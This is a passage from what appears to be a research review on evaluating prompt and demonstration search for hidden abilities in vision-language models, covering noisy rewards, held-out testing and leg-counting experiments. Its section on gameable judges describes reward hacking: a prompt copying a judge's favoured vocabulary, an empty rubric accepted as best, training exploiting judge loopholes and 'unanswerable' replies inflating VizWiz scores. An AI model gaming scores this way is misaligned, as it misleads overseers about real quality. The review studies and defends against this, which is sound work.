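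The average is less reassuring when successes are rare, as they are with many hidden capabilities. If 1% of sets work and the rule accepts 5% of wrong answers, about five out of six rewards are false. In 90 trials, the selector would get four or five false rewards and about one real success, and it would need other queries to tell them apart.

One-sided errors can do more harm if they affect some demonstration sets more than others. Suppose one set leads to 70% correct answers in full sentences, and another to 60% correct answers in single words. If exact matching rejects 30% of the correct sentences and 5% of the correct words, the observed scores are 49% and 57%. The worse set scores higher, and more queries would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong choice.

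A wrong reference answer also differs from random noise because it stays wrong in every training pass. If the label for the three-legged peacock were "2", the search would repeatedly reward demonstrations that strengthen the training prior. Wahi saw a similar effect with written prompts, where a corrupted label led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules.

### Experiments with wrong rewards

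The best evidence on how much noise training can tolerate comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These experiments mostly use math problems, and they update the language model that answers the questions, not a selector.

Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong answers did more harm than some earlier studies had suggested. In one of those studies, training on supposedly 100% incorrect answers came within 5% of training on correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those answers and found that eight were correct. They then used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual review to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 when trained on these than when trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0% lower on two other competitions. The model trained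 on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so any gain over the untrained model may have come from better formatting.

The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Real errors also lowered accuracy, by 5 to 12% across five models trained on the 600 original BIRD examples instead of the corrected ones.

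Other results vary by model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) sampled 96 answers per training problem and used the most common incorrect one as the reference. Qwen models still generalised when nearly all references were corrupted, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. Because a checker decided which answers were incorrect, some of these references may have been right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate false rewards mainly on tasks where they are already strong. In *VIMPO* (2026), flipping 25% of rewards harmed both GRPO and the paper's own training method, but the latter still performed better.

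A strong model can do well with poor rewards because it already has the skill. Chen and colleagues' selector starts from random weights, so it has no existing skill to rely on and is probably less tolerant of noisy rewards.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of GRPO with constant error rates, that accuracy rises if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if the reverse is true. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction with mistakes that real automated checks make, and found that training didn't amplify them. However, close to half of the reward given by mistake went to solutions with real bugs, and these were concentrated on certain tasks, a pattern that an average error rate can obscure.

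Constant error rates are also a strong assumption. Cai and colleagues simulated a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format. It was more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones in both formats, yet training a small Qwen model with it lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

### Correcting for known error rates

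Replacing each observed reward $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r - \rho_0)/(1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)$ corrects the average error, but subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this correction exactly. If we divide by the variance instead, as Chen and colleagues do, the correction only multiplies the update by a constant. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization.

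Their more stable version gives an accepted answer a weight of $\rho_1$ and a rejected one a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$. On average, the updates for correct answers cancel out, and wrong answers lose probability. They estimate $\rho_1$ by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B |
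|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules, then recheck rejections | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Recheck and correct the update | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

On its own, rechecking rejected answers didn't help three of the four models, perhaps because the second checker also accepted some wrong answers. Correcting the update helped all four. But when Zhu and Kang tried the same correction with wrong references for half the problems, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO. The correction can offset a known rate of mistakes, but it can't identify which references are wrong.

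It would also work poorly for demonstration search because, like Nie and colleagues' method with fixed advantages, it learns mostly by lowering the probability of failures.

### Fresh queries and second tests

The simplest protection against the winner's curse is to score the chosen prompt on queries not used in the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model never trains on the queries, because choosing the prompt is enough to bias its score. Holding out queries leaves fewer labelled examples for the search. The protection is also lost if the evaluator changes the search after a disappointing score and reuses the same queries.

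Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh queries. This added a tenth to the compute for a search with 16 queries and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to detect a small improvement. Detecting one would take a few hundred queries.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method for getting more from a limited supply of queries. SIREN keeps a shortlist of prompts from the search and repeatedly splits a separate set of queries in two. It uses one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure accuracy, then averages the results over the splits. In the main experiments, the weights are nearly equal. Two prompts that score 70% and 60% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, for an estimate of about 65%. The method is therefore better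 suited to estimating the typical quality of a shortlist than the quality of its best prompt.

Another option is to retest the finalists on new queries. The first test of 64 prompts takes 6,400 runs, and scoring the best four on 400 new queries each adds 1,600. If the four are equally good and the evaluator uses only the new scores, the winner's score overstates its true performance by 2.5 points instead of 11.5. Sequential halving also gives finalists more trials, but their running totals still include the lucky results that helped them advance.

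A second test doesn't necessarily improve the search. Hu and Tang chose a new instruction on half of the queries and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 queries, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse on average than with the simple rule, a difference within the noise.

### Repeated sampling and shrinkage

Sampling several answers per query reduces the noise from random decoding, but not the noise from the choice of queries. Suppose a prompt succeeds 90% of the time on half of all queries and 30% of the time on the rest. One answer to each of 100 random queries gives a standard error of 4.9 points. Four answers to each query lower it to 3.6, but using those 400 runs on 400 different queries would lower it to 2.4. Repeated sampling makes most sense when new labelled queries are hard to get and the model is quick to run.

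Shrinkage needs no extra runs. It moves each score towards the average of all the prompts:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\text{score} - \text{average}).$$

In the example where true accuracies vary by 5 points, this adjustment lowers the winner's 76% to 68%. It can also change the ranking if some prompts had more trials than others. With the same average and spread, 9 correct answers out of 10 gives an estimate of 63%, while 160 out of 200 gives 74%.

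The spread $s$ has to be estimated from the scores themselves, and a small search gives a poor estimate. Across 151 runs with 16 queries, Hu and Tang's shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

The formula also assumes that true accuracies follow a bell curve, which is doubtful in a search for hidden capabilities. If 63 prompts have an accuracy of 10% and one has 60%, shrinkage would lower a score of 60% on 100 queries to about 50%. A prompt with 10% accuracy would almost never score that high by luck, so the evaluator would do better to retest the prompt on fresh queries.

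## Rewards and judges that can be gamed

Retesting a winning prompt on fresh queries removes the effect of luck, but it can't correct a scoring rule that gives credit for the wrong thing. Suppose two demonstration sets each lead to 60% correct answers, but one also changes the model's phrasing so that a judge accepts a quarter of its wrong answers. That set scores 70%, and will score about 70% again on fresh queries. Raising a score this way, without improving the quality it is supposed to measure, is called reward hacking.

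### The gap between score and quality

The score that a search optimises is its proxy reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the proxy gap as the average proxy reward $\hat r$ minus the average true quality $r$:

$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r].$$

Here $\pi$ is any way of producing answers, such as a model with a particular prompt. Both quantities must be on the same scale. In the example, the gap is 10 points for one set and zero for the other.

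A gap can mislead a search only when it differs between prompts, because the search can then raise its score by moving to prompts with a larger gap. A checker that adds five points to every prompt's score still ranks the prompts correctly.

None of this requires a change to the model's weights. If the judge scores some of the model's answers too highly, a search that keeps whatever scores well can exploit the judge's flaw without representing it. In Chen and colleagues' method, a shortcut that works on one training query can also spread to the others through the selector's shared weights.

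### How far selection moves the outputs

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ answers from the model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, limits how far this moves the outputs. Rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be an answer's position between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A random answer has a uniformly distributed $u$, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, the divergence is

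$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only make the KL divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. Wahi credits this bound to Beirami and colleagues. For $n = 64$ it gives $4.16 - 0.98 = 3.17$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Selection also can't make any answer more than 64 times as likely as before.

The same bound applies to choosing the best of 64 randomly drawn demonstration sets, so the model's answers differ from those it gives with random sets by at most 3.17 nats. Limiting prompt length gives no such guarantee, because one added line can completely change a model's behaviour.

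The distance gives a useful limit on the risk only for small searches. If the scoring error $\hat r - r$ always lies within a range of width $M$, a move of $d$ nats can change the proxy gap by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. With four candidates, this bound is 56% of $M$. With 20 or more, it exceeds $M$, which is already the largest change possible, so the bound is uninformative for a search over 64.

A small example by Wahi shows why the distance alone does not predict harm. A model has five possible answers, and two faulty rules score them. One rule overrates two poor answers that together make up 4% of the model's output. The other overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the output. His numbers give the following averages for best-of-$n$ sampling.

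| Answers sampled | Rare answers overrated: score | True quality | Common answer overrated: score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | below 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | below 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | below 0.01 |

With eight samples, selecting with the first rule shifts the outputs by 1.11 nats and more than doubles their true quality. Selecting with the second rule shifts them by only 0.67 nats but removes nearly all of their true quality. The second rule does more harm with a smaller shift because its error affects an answer the model already gives often.

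*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The table shows the second and the last. Longer sequences of rises and falls are possible if true quality is high at several separate points along the proxy scale. The proxy reward goes up in every case, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone which of these is happening.

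### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

The clearest reported case of reward hacking in prompt search comes from contract review. Wahi ran a system in which a language model checked contract clauses for violations and explained its decisions. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, and an optimiser rewrote the prompt to raise the judge's scores. One revision made the model open every explanation with set phrases full of terms that the judge weighted heavily. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change.

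The problem was visible because the system scored the decision, the flagged text and the explanation separately. A single combined score would have shown an improvement.

This is one author's account of his own system. His second paper retells the case, so the two papers amount to one observation. He says precision was unchanged but gives no figures, and his pass rates come from single runs. The two percentages, 23.1% and 80.0%, are also hard to reconcile with his test suites. Among suites of up to 100 cases, only one with 65 could produce both, and none of his ten is that size. The rates may pool several suites, or the judge may have scored different numbers of explanations before and after, such as 3 of 13 and then 12 of 15. The rise is probably too large to be an accident, but its exact size is uncertain.

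A simpler flaw in the scoring can have the same effect. In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser revised a judge to bring its ratings of computer code closer to human ratings, and one revision replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the scoring program filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. This happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's output, reducing the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system accepted the empty rubric as its best version until a person noticed.

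### Judges that look at images

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial features of an image change the score a vision-language judge gives it. They generated 500 pictures from written instructions, altering some details so that the pictures matched the instructions to varying degrees. Eight models then scored how well each picture matched its instructions, before and after edits that left the depicted scene unchanged, such as adjusting the brightness or framing, or adding text and markings.

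Every judge gave edited pictures higher average scores in most combinations of edit and subject. GPT-4o-mini, the most robust by this count, did so in 22 of 34 (64.7%). This is limited evidence, because the count includes any rise, however small, and chance alone would produce about 17. The size of the changes is more convincing. One type of edit raised GPT-4.1's average score for pictures of people from 1.65 to 1.90, and another raised the average for indoor scenes from 1.11 to 2.30 when the judge was LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open-weight model.

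Warnings in the judge's instructions barely helped. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the most effective edit raised scores by 10.4% under the standard instructions, by 10.1% when the judge was told to ignore superficial changes, and by 7.4% when it reasoned step by step. Hwang and colleagues call this a partial improvement, but the absolute increases were nearly the same, at 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13 points. The last percentage is lower mainly because step-by-step reasoning also raised the scores of unedited pictures.

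These results apply most directly to searches over prompts for image generators, where the prompt affects the picture. In visual question answering, the demonstrations affect the written answer but not the query image, so a judge that gives bright pictures higher scores does so equally for every set of demonstrations.

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well vision-language models judge written answers. Each of 22 models saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. The benchmark has over 60,000 such pairs in 25 languages. On the half with human-derived preferences, where random guessing would score 50%, GPT-5 averaged 81.3% and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8%. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored 49.5%. Replies in the wrong format counted as errors, which may have lowered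 some of these scores. GPT-5 scored 87.7% on mathematics but only 60.9% on general requests.

A judge's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how easily a search could exploit it. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B have almost the same average accuracy, 62.2% and 61.9%. But when Laskar and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, accuracy changed by 2.5 points for the larger model and 36.4 points for the smaller one. If a prompt search always showed the new prompt's answer in the favoured position, the smaller judge would approve many revisions that changed nothing. Accuracy can also vary by language. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell to 62.0% in Kazakh, so a demonstration set that led the model to answer in another language could change how reliably the judge scored the answers.

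### Which weaknesses a search finds

A judge may have many weaknesses that never affect a search. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict which weakness training will exploit first. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges mark as correct. For each kind, they measured how often the model in training produces it and how often the judge accepts it, and called the product of these two rates *exposure*.

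Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen language model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Before this training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses fell into any of these 14 kinds of answer, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to give each kind in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of cases. They varied these shares independently of what the judges accepted.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, training exploited the judge. The first weakness to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six, and was the model's most frequent type of worthless answer in only two. In six further runs, the researchers paired a weakness that had higher exposure with one that ranked higher on a single factor, and the one with higher exposure took hold first every time. A judge's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict whether training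 would exploit it. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate judge in only one run.

The evidence comes from one small text model, known weaknesses and artificially raised frequencies, but the principle should also apply to demonstration search. A search can reinforce a bad answer only if some of the demonstration sets it tries produce that answer and the scoring rule accepts it. If only 1% of the answers in Chen and colleagues' training showed a certain flaw and the scoring rule accepted half of them, about 1,800 of the 360,000 runs would still earn a false reward.

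All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. On these, a worthless answer may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so it gets a large advantage, as a lone false reward does in Chen and colleagues' method. Searches for hidden capabilities carry the same risk because real successes are rare in them too.

### What exact matching rewards

Scoring by exact match with the reference answer, instead of using a judge, removes the judge's preferences for certain wordings. But a prompt can still gain points in other ways, most obviously by getting the model to answer in the expected format. According to Gurari and colleagues, 67% of the human answers in VizWiz are one word long and another 21% are two, so a model that replies in a full sentence would get almost no credit, however well it understood the picture.

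In the supplement by Chen and colleagues, the zero-shot prompt contains only the image and the question, with no instruction about the form of the answer. They write that demonstrations first make the output format more correct, and that further gains depend on how the demonstrations and the query interact. Part of the improvement over the zero-shot prompt may therefore come only from the model learning to be brief. A fairer baseline would add a sentence to the zero-shot prompt asking for a one- or two-word answer.

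Demonstrations can also teach the model which answers are common. In a multiple-choice test, two demonstrations with the same answer letter may push the model towards that letter, which raises its score if that letter is correct more often than the others. OK-VQA is better protected against this than most benchmarks because Marino and colleagues removed questions with overused answers.

VizWiz is much easier to game. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists 5,542 of the 20,523 training questions in the 2020 release as unanswerable (27%), and 1,382 of the 4,319 validation questions (32%). A question counts as unanswerable when at least half of the annotators marked it so. A program that always replied "unanswerable" would therefore score roughly 32 on the validation set. The score would be lower where annotators chose "unsuitable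 image" instead, and higher with partial credit on other questions. For comparison, Qwen-VL's zero-shot score was 32.8.

A search would quickly find the reply "unanswerable". If 27% of the candidates are answered "unanswerable", 47% of random pairs contain at least one of them and 7% contain two. If the model succeeds on fewer than 27% of queries of some type, a pair that always leads it to reply "unanswerable" would earn more reward than real attempts to answer.

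With the trained selector, Qwen-VL scored 53.6, more than it could get by giving the same reply to every question. But the whole gain of 20.8 points over the zero-shot prompt could still come from unanswerable questions, if the model started recognising 65% of them and did no better on answerable ones. Such a gain might be real, because it is useful for a blind person to know that a photo doesn't show what they asked about, but only if the model bases its reply on the picture and not just on the demonstrations. An evaluator could check this by counting how often the model says "unanswerable" when the question has an answer.

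### Defences and what they miss

The most direct protection against gaming is a second measure that the search does not optimise. Wahi used one to see that the explanations' scores had risen without the explanations getting better. The second measure should not rely on the same judge, because new queries scored by that judge reveal memorised cases but not a flaw in the judge. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on the 19 held out. He takes this as evidence that the improvement generalises, but 10.5 points is only two cases, and wording that exploited a flaw in the judge would have raised both rates. A second measure, like held-out queries, loses its value once the evaluator uses it to choose between prompts.

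Khalaf and colleagues use a second measure to estimate the number of samples at which true quality peaks, so that their algorithm can stop there. The algorithm needs examples with trustworthy scores, and if an evaluator had enough of those, the search could optimise the trustworthy scores directly.

Balancing the answers in the test set prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same reply. If half of the questions were unanswerable, always replying "unanswerable" would score 50% at telling the two kinds apart, which is chance. But balancing doesn't remove other cues. If most unanswerable photos were blurred, a model that replied "unanswerable" to every blurred photo would still do well, even if it could have read some of them. Balancing also doesn't address format. One could balance the answers within each demonstration set too, but that would rule out some sets that help for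 good reasons.

Near-duplicates of the query can also leak the answer, because a demonstration with almost the same image and question reveals it. A program can drop every candidate whose embedding is too close to the query's, but it will miss a different photo of the same product with the same brand name as the answer. A stricter threshold would also remove examples that are merely relevant. To detect leaks of every kind, Wahi adds an "impossible" case, whose reference answer no system would give without seeing it. In one suite, agents with access to saved results scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68.1% without access, and their passing an impossible case revealed the leak. But a system that copied answers only some of the time could fail the impossible case and escape detection.

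Several judges work best when their mistakes are unrelated. If three judges each independently accept a certain wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote accepts it 10.4% of the time and a unanimous vote only 0.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20%. Shared mistakes are likely, since all eight judges Hwang and colleagues tested responded to superficial edits. One robust judge may be better than a panel of weak ones. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a small model built to verify answers accepted each of the 14 worthless answers on at most 0.4% of problems and was never exploited during training.

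Repairing a judge one flaw at a time is less promising. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first weakness that training had exploited, training exploited another, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric over four rounds without raising its agreement with reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Having the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, but that is only three more of the 54 items.

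Finally, an evaluator can read the winning prompts. This works well for written instructions, where copied answers or a paragraph of the judge's favourite terms are easy to spot. But Wahi points out that a readable prompt can have effects nobody would predict from reading it. The prompts that Plitsis and colleagues found for image generators sounded ordinary but produced heavily skewed pictures. Demonstration sets are harder to inspect, because each one is a pair of normal questions with correct answers, and a trained selector picks a new pair for every query. Two photos labelled "unanswerable" look harmless in any single prompt. To see the pattern, an evaluator has to count how often the selector picks such pairs and read the model's answers next to the pictures.

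## Whether a found prompt reveals an ability or supplies the answer

Even when a demonstration set holds up on new queries and under a second measure of quality, the reason for the higher score can remain unclear. Suppose a search finds a pair of demonstrations that changes a model's leg count for a three-legged peacock from 2 to 3, and the pair also works on other altered animals. The prompt may have brought out an ability to count the legs that the model already had. It may instead have taught the model something it lacked, as a French-English dictionary would in the translation example of Greenblatt and colleagues. Or the model may be reaching the right answer without counting, for example by repeating the answer of the last demonstration.

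A found prompt reveals a hidden capability only when it releases an ability the model already has. If the prompt teaches the model something new, the gain shows what the model can do with extra information. If the prompt supplies a shortcut, the gain disappears when the queries change so that the shortcut no longer applies. A single gain can have several of these causes, so the practical question is how much each contributes.

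### One success in four tries

An evaluator might conclude that a model can answer a question if any of several prompts gets it right. This standard is far too generous. If each of $k$ prompts independently leads to a correct answer with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that guesses at random on four-choice questions has $p = 0.25$, so at least one of four prompts succeeds on 68% of questions, and at least one of sixteen succeeds on 99%. Leg counts from 1 to 5 are only slightly harder to guess, since four guesses include the right count 59% of the time.

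On 100 four-choice questions, the guessing model would average 25 correct answers with one prompt fixed in advance and 29 or 30 with the highest-scoring of four prompts. If the evaluator counts a question as correct when any of the four prompts gets it right, the average rises to 68. Real prompts often lead to the same answer, which lowers the last figure by an amount that has to be measured separately.

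Chen and colleagues' trained selector avoids this problem because it must choose one demonstration set for each test query without seeing the answer. If the model were only guessing, every set would work equally often, and the selector would score 25% on new questions no matter how many sets it had tried in training. Its lead over random demonstrations on OK-VQA therefore can't come from trying many sets on a question and counting it as correct if any of them succeeds, although the lead could still come partly from a shortcut such as a better answer format.

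For a single four-choice question, an evaluator can retest the successful prompt with the options in a new order. A model that guesses at random each time would pass four of these retests 0.4% of the time.

### Pictures that contradict a training prior

The best evidence that demonstrations can bring out an ability comes from the Princeton study with the three-legged peacock. Wang and colleagues tested models on 510 altered pictures that contradict a training prior and 650 ordinary ones. They made both kinds with the same image generator, so a difference in style is unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy. A picture entered the test only if two annotators who didn't know the intended answer both chose that answer. This check and others for image quality removed 426 of the 936 altered candidates.

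With sixteen demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points overall on contradicting pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The table shows the gains by task.

| Task | Contradicting pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Leg counts | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Animal colours | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Traffic-sign shapes | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |

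These figures don't quite match the headline result. Weighted by the number of pictures in each task, they average 22.6 points on contradicting pictures and 1.0 on ordinary ones. The paper also gives two values for the 32-billion-parameter model's colour gain on contradicting pictures, 15.3 and 26.7 points. The pattern holds in all five tasks, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

Five models with 27 to 38 billion parameters, each from a different family, gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points across all pictures, so the gain isn't specific to one model family either.

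These gains are averages over randomly drawn demonstration sets, so they can't come from selecting a set that happened to score well. A search would have more opportunity to find shortcuts, but it might well find better sets too. On leg counts, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sampled sets, far more than random decoding would normally produce on 200 pictures.

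The answers in each set are balanced so that a model can't gain by repeating the most common one, but the balance itself gives the model information. About 60% of the answers in a balanced set are odd numbers, though real animals almost never have one, three or five legs. A model could learn from this to abandon the usual answer and guess. Qwen3-VL 32B went from 4.2% to 35.8% on the contradicting leg pictures. Blind guessing among five counts would score 20%, so guessing could account for half of that gain.

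It can't explain the rest. Accuracy on ordinary animals stayed far above 20%, so the model was still using the pictures. The accuracy of Gemma-4 31B, another open-weight model, rose from 21.3% to 70.1% on the contradicting leg pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B reached 96.7% on the contradicting colours, where it had six options.

The direction task has a more serious problem, because all of its contradicting pictures show objects facing up or down and none of its ordinary ones do. A balanced set makes these two answers look common, which could raise accuracy on the contradicting pictures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the task as a test of rare orientations instead of a matched comparison.

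### Whether the demonstration pictures matter

If the demonstrations help only through their format or how often each answer appears, they should still help without their pictures. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed the sixteen demonstrations and measured how well Qwen3-VL 32B then counted animal legs.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on leg counts |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Animals with leg counts | 54.4 |
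| Simple shapes with counts | 43.5 |
| Animals with leg counts, but no question text | 38.9 |
| Animals with colours | 34.6 |
| Blank images with leg counts | 28.4 |
| Traffic signs with shapes | 25.2 |

With blank images, the whole gain disappeared, although the prompt still contained the same answers in the same format. In the row for simple shapes, pictures of circles produced half of the gain, even though they contain nothing about animals or legs and so can't teach the model how to recognise a leg. The most likely explanation is that they led the model to count objects, which it could already do. Without any demonstrations, it counted up to eight circles with 93.8% accuracy.

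Studies of image captioning suggest the opposite. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) gave seven open-weight models up to 32 demonstrations, each an image with its caption. When they replaced the demonstration images with black ones and kept the captions, most models scored about the same, and two models improved on two of the three benchmarks. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the text of the demonstrations.

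The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. For each query, dos Santos and colleagues retrieved the demonstrations with the most similar images. If the query shows a surfer, the retrieved captions probably describe surfers too, so a model can write a good caption by adapting them. The answer "5" without its picture gives a model no similar help in counting the peacock's legs. Model size may also matter. The captioning models had at most 9 billion parameters, and dos Santos and colleagues say larger ones still need testing.

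How an evaluator removes the images can also affect the result, and replacing them with blank ones is a fairer test than deleting them. One captioning model, Idefics2 before instruction tuning, did about as well with black images as with real ones but much worse with no images. dos Santos and colleagues suggest that a prompt of captions alone was too unlike the alternating images and text the model was trained on.

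### Hiding the misleading part of the picture

If the network already has the ability, it should be possible to bring it out without adding information. Wang and colleagues tried this by hiding parts of the query image from the network.

A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of tokens, vectors that each represent roughly one patch of the picture. Wang and colleagues used two existing methods to find the words closest in meaning to each token. In the peacock picture, some tokens correspond to "peacock" and support the usual answer, while others correspond to "leg" and support the correct one. They grouped any token that fitted both descriptions with those supporting the usual answer.

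The researchers first measured attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each token when it generates an answer. With sixteen demonstrations, all four models they examined put less attention on misleading tokens like "peacock" and more on tokens like "leg". This fits the idea that the prompt releases an existing ability, but the shift in attention can't fully explain the gains. Attention to the misleading tokens fell further in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 32-billion one, yet the smaller model gained only 6 points on leg counts, compared with 20.7 for the larger.

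The masking test is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues blocked the misleading tokens while the model answered prompts without demonstrations. As a control, they blocked the same number of other image tokens, chosen at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 32B over all pictures.

| Task | No change | Random tokens blocked | Misleading tokens blocked | Sixteen demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
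| Leg counts | 32.1 | 28.2 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Animal colours | 80.3 | 83.8 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Traffic-sign shapes | 86.4 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Direction | 73.2 | 70.0 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Relative position | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 71.0 |

Blocking tokens can't give the model new information, so these gains have to come from abilities it already had. Hiding the animal's identity worked better than sixteen demonstrations on colours and achieved about two-thirds of their gain on leg counts. The published averages imply that the model's accuracy on the contradicting leg pictures rose from about 3% to about 32%. Guessing would give 20%, so the model wasn't just guessing once it lost its usual answer. Gemma-4 31B showed the same pattern, with leg-counting accuracy rising from 40.9% to 58.8%.

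Wang and colleagues had to know in advance which cue was misleading to run this test, so an evaluator can't use it to look for an unsuspected ability. For direction and relative position, where no single cue gives the usual answer, they blocked the tokens for the named object instead. They also ran the attention and masking tests only on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the explanation for the 235-billion-parameter model's 27.2-point gain is an extrapolation.

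### Where sixteen demonstrations were not enough

Demonstrations should help much less when the model can't do the task reliably without them. Wang and colleagues found this in two tests. On altered animals, the gain was smaller for four and five legs than for lower counts. They then tested pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, 50 for each number. Priors about animals from training don't interfere with this task, but demonstrations helped with only some numbers, and accuracy for 10 and 15 fell below the zero-shot level.

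With 50 pictures per number, the margin of error is about 14 points at 50% accuracy, so the individual drops may be noise. The lack of a consistent gain is more informative. If demonstrations could teach careful counting, accuracy should have improved here, where the model had the most to learn.

Together with the masking test, this is good evidence for release. It shows only that ordinary demonstrations didn't make high counts reliable. Another prompt might still work, so it doesn't prove that the model can't count to 16.

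### Small gains, losses and copying

Several studies have found that demonstrations do little to improve vision-language models' performance, or even harm it. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on standard benchmarks. They compared the zero-shot score with the best of four scores, from one, two, four and eight demonstrations, which favours demonstrations. Even so, on three benchmarks of multi-step questions, the score with demonstrations was higher in only 15 of 42 comparisons.

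The found prompts won 10 of 12 comparisons on OK-VQA, but much of the improvement may come from answering in the right format. OK-VQA's scoring requires a match with a human answer, while the multi-step questions were scored by a language-model judge that could accept different wordings. Llama 3.2 11B gained the most on OK-VQA, rising from 20.1 zero-shot to 44.0. A zero-shot score that low for a model of its kind suggests that many of its answers were in the wrong format.

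Huang and colleagues' results agree with Wang and colleagues' more than their conclusions do. Huang and colleagues found that demonstrations helped little on general questions, where a model's usual way of answering is mostly right. Wang and colleagues likewise found little benefit on ordinary pictures. Demonstrations can bring out little more if the model is already using its ability.

The papers disagree more about demonstrations from a different source. Huang and colleagues gave two older models OK-VQA queries with demonstrations from TextVQA, and vice versa. Adding more of these demonstrations brought little or no improvement, whereas one of the models, OpenFlamingo, improved steadily with examples from the query's own dataset. They infer that OpenFlamingo may have learned nothing beyond the answer format. Yet demonstrations of counting circles helped Qwen3-VL 32B count legs. Both of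 those tasks require counting, whereas reading a shop sign for TextVQA has little in common with knowing which president the teddy bear is named after for OK-VQA, so Huang and colleagues' demonstrations may have been irrelevant to the queries.

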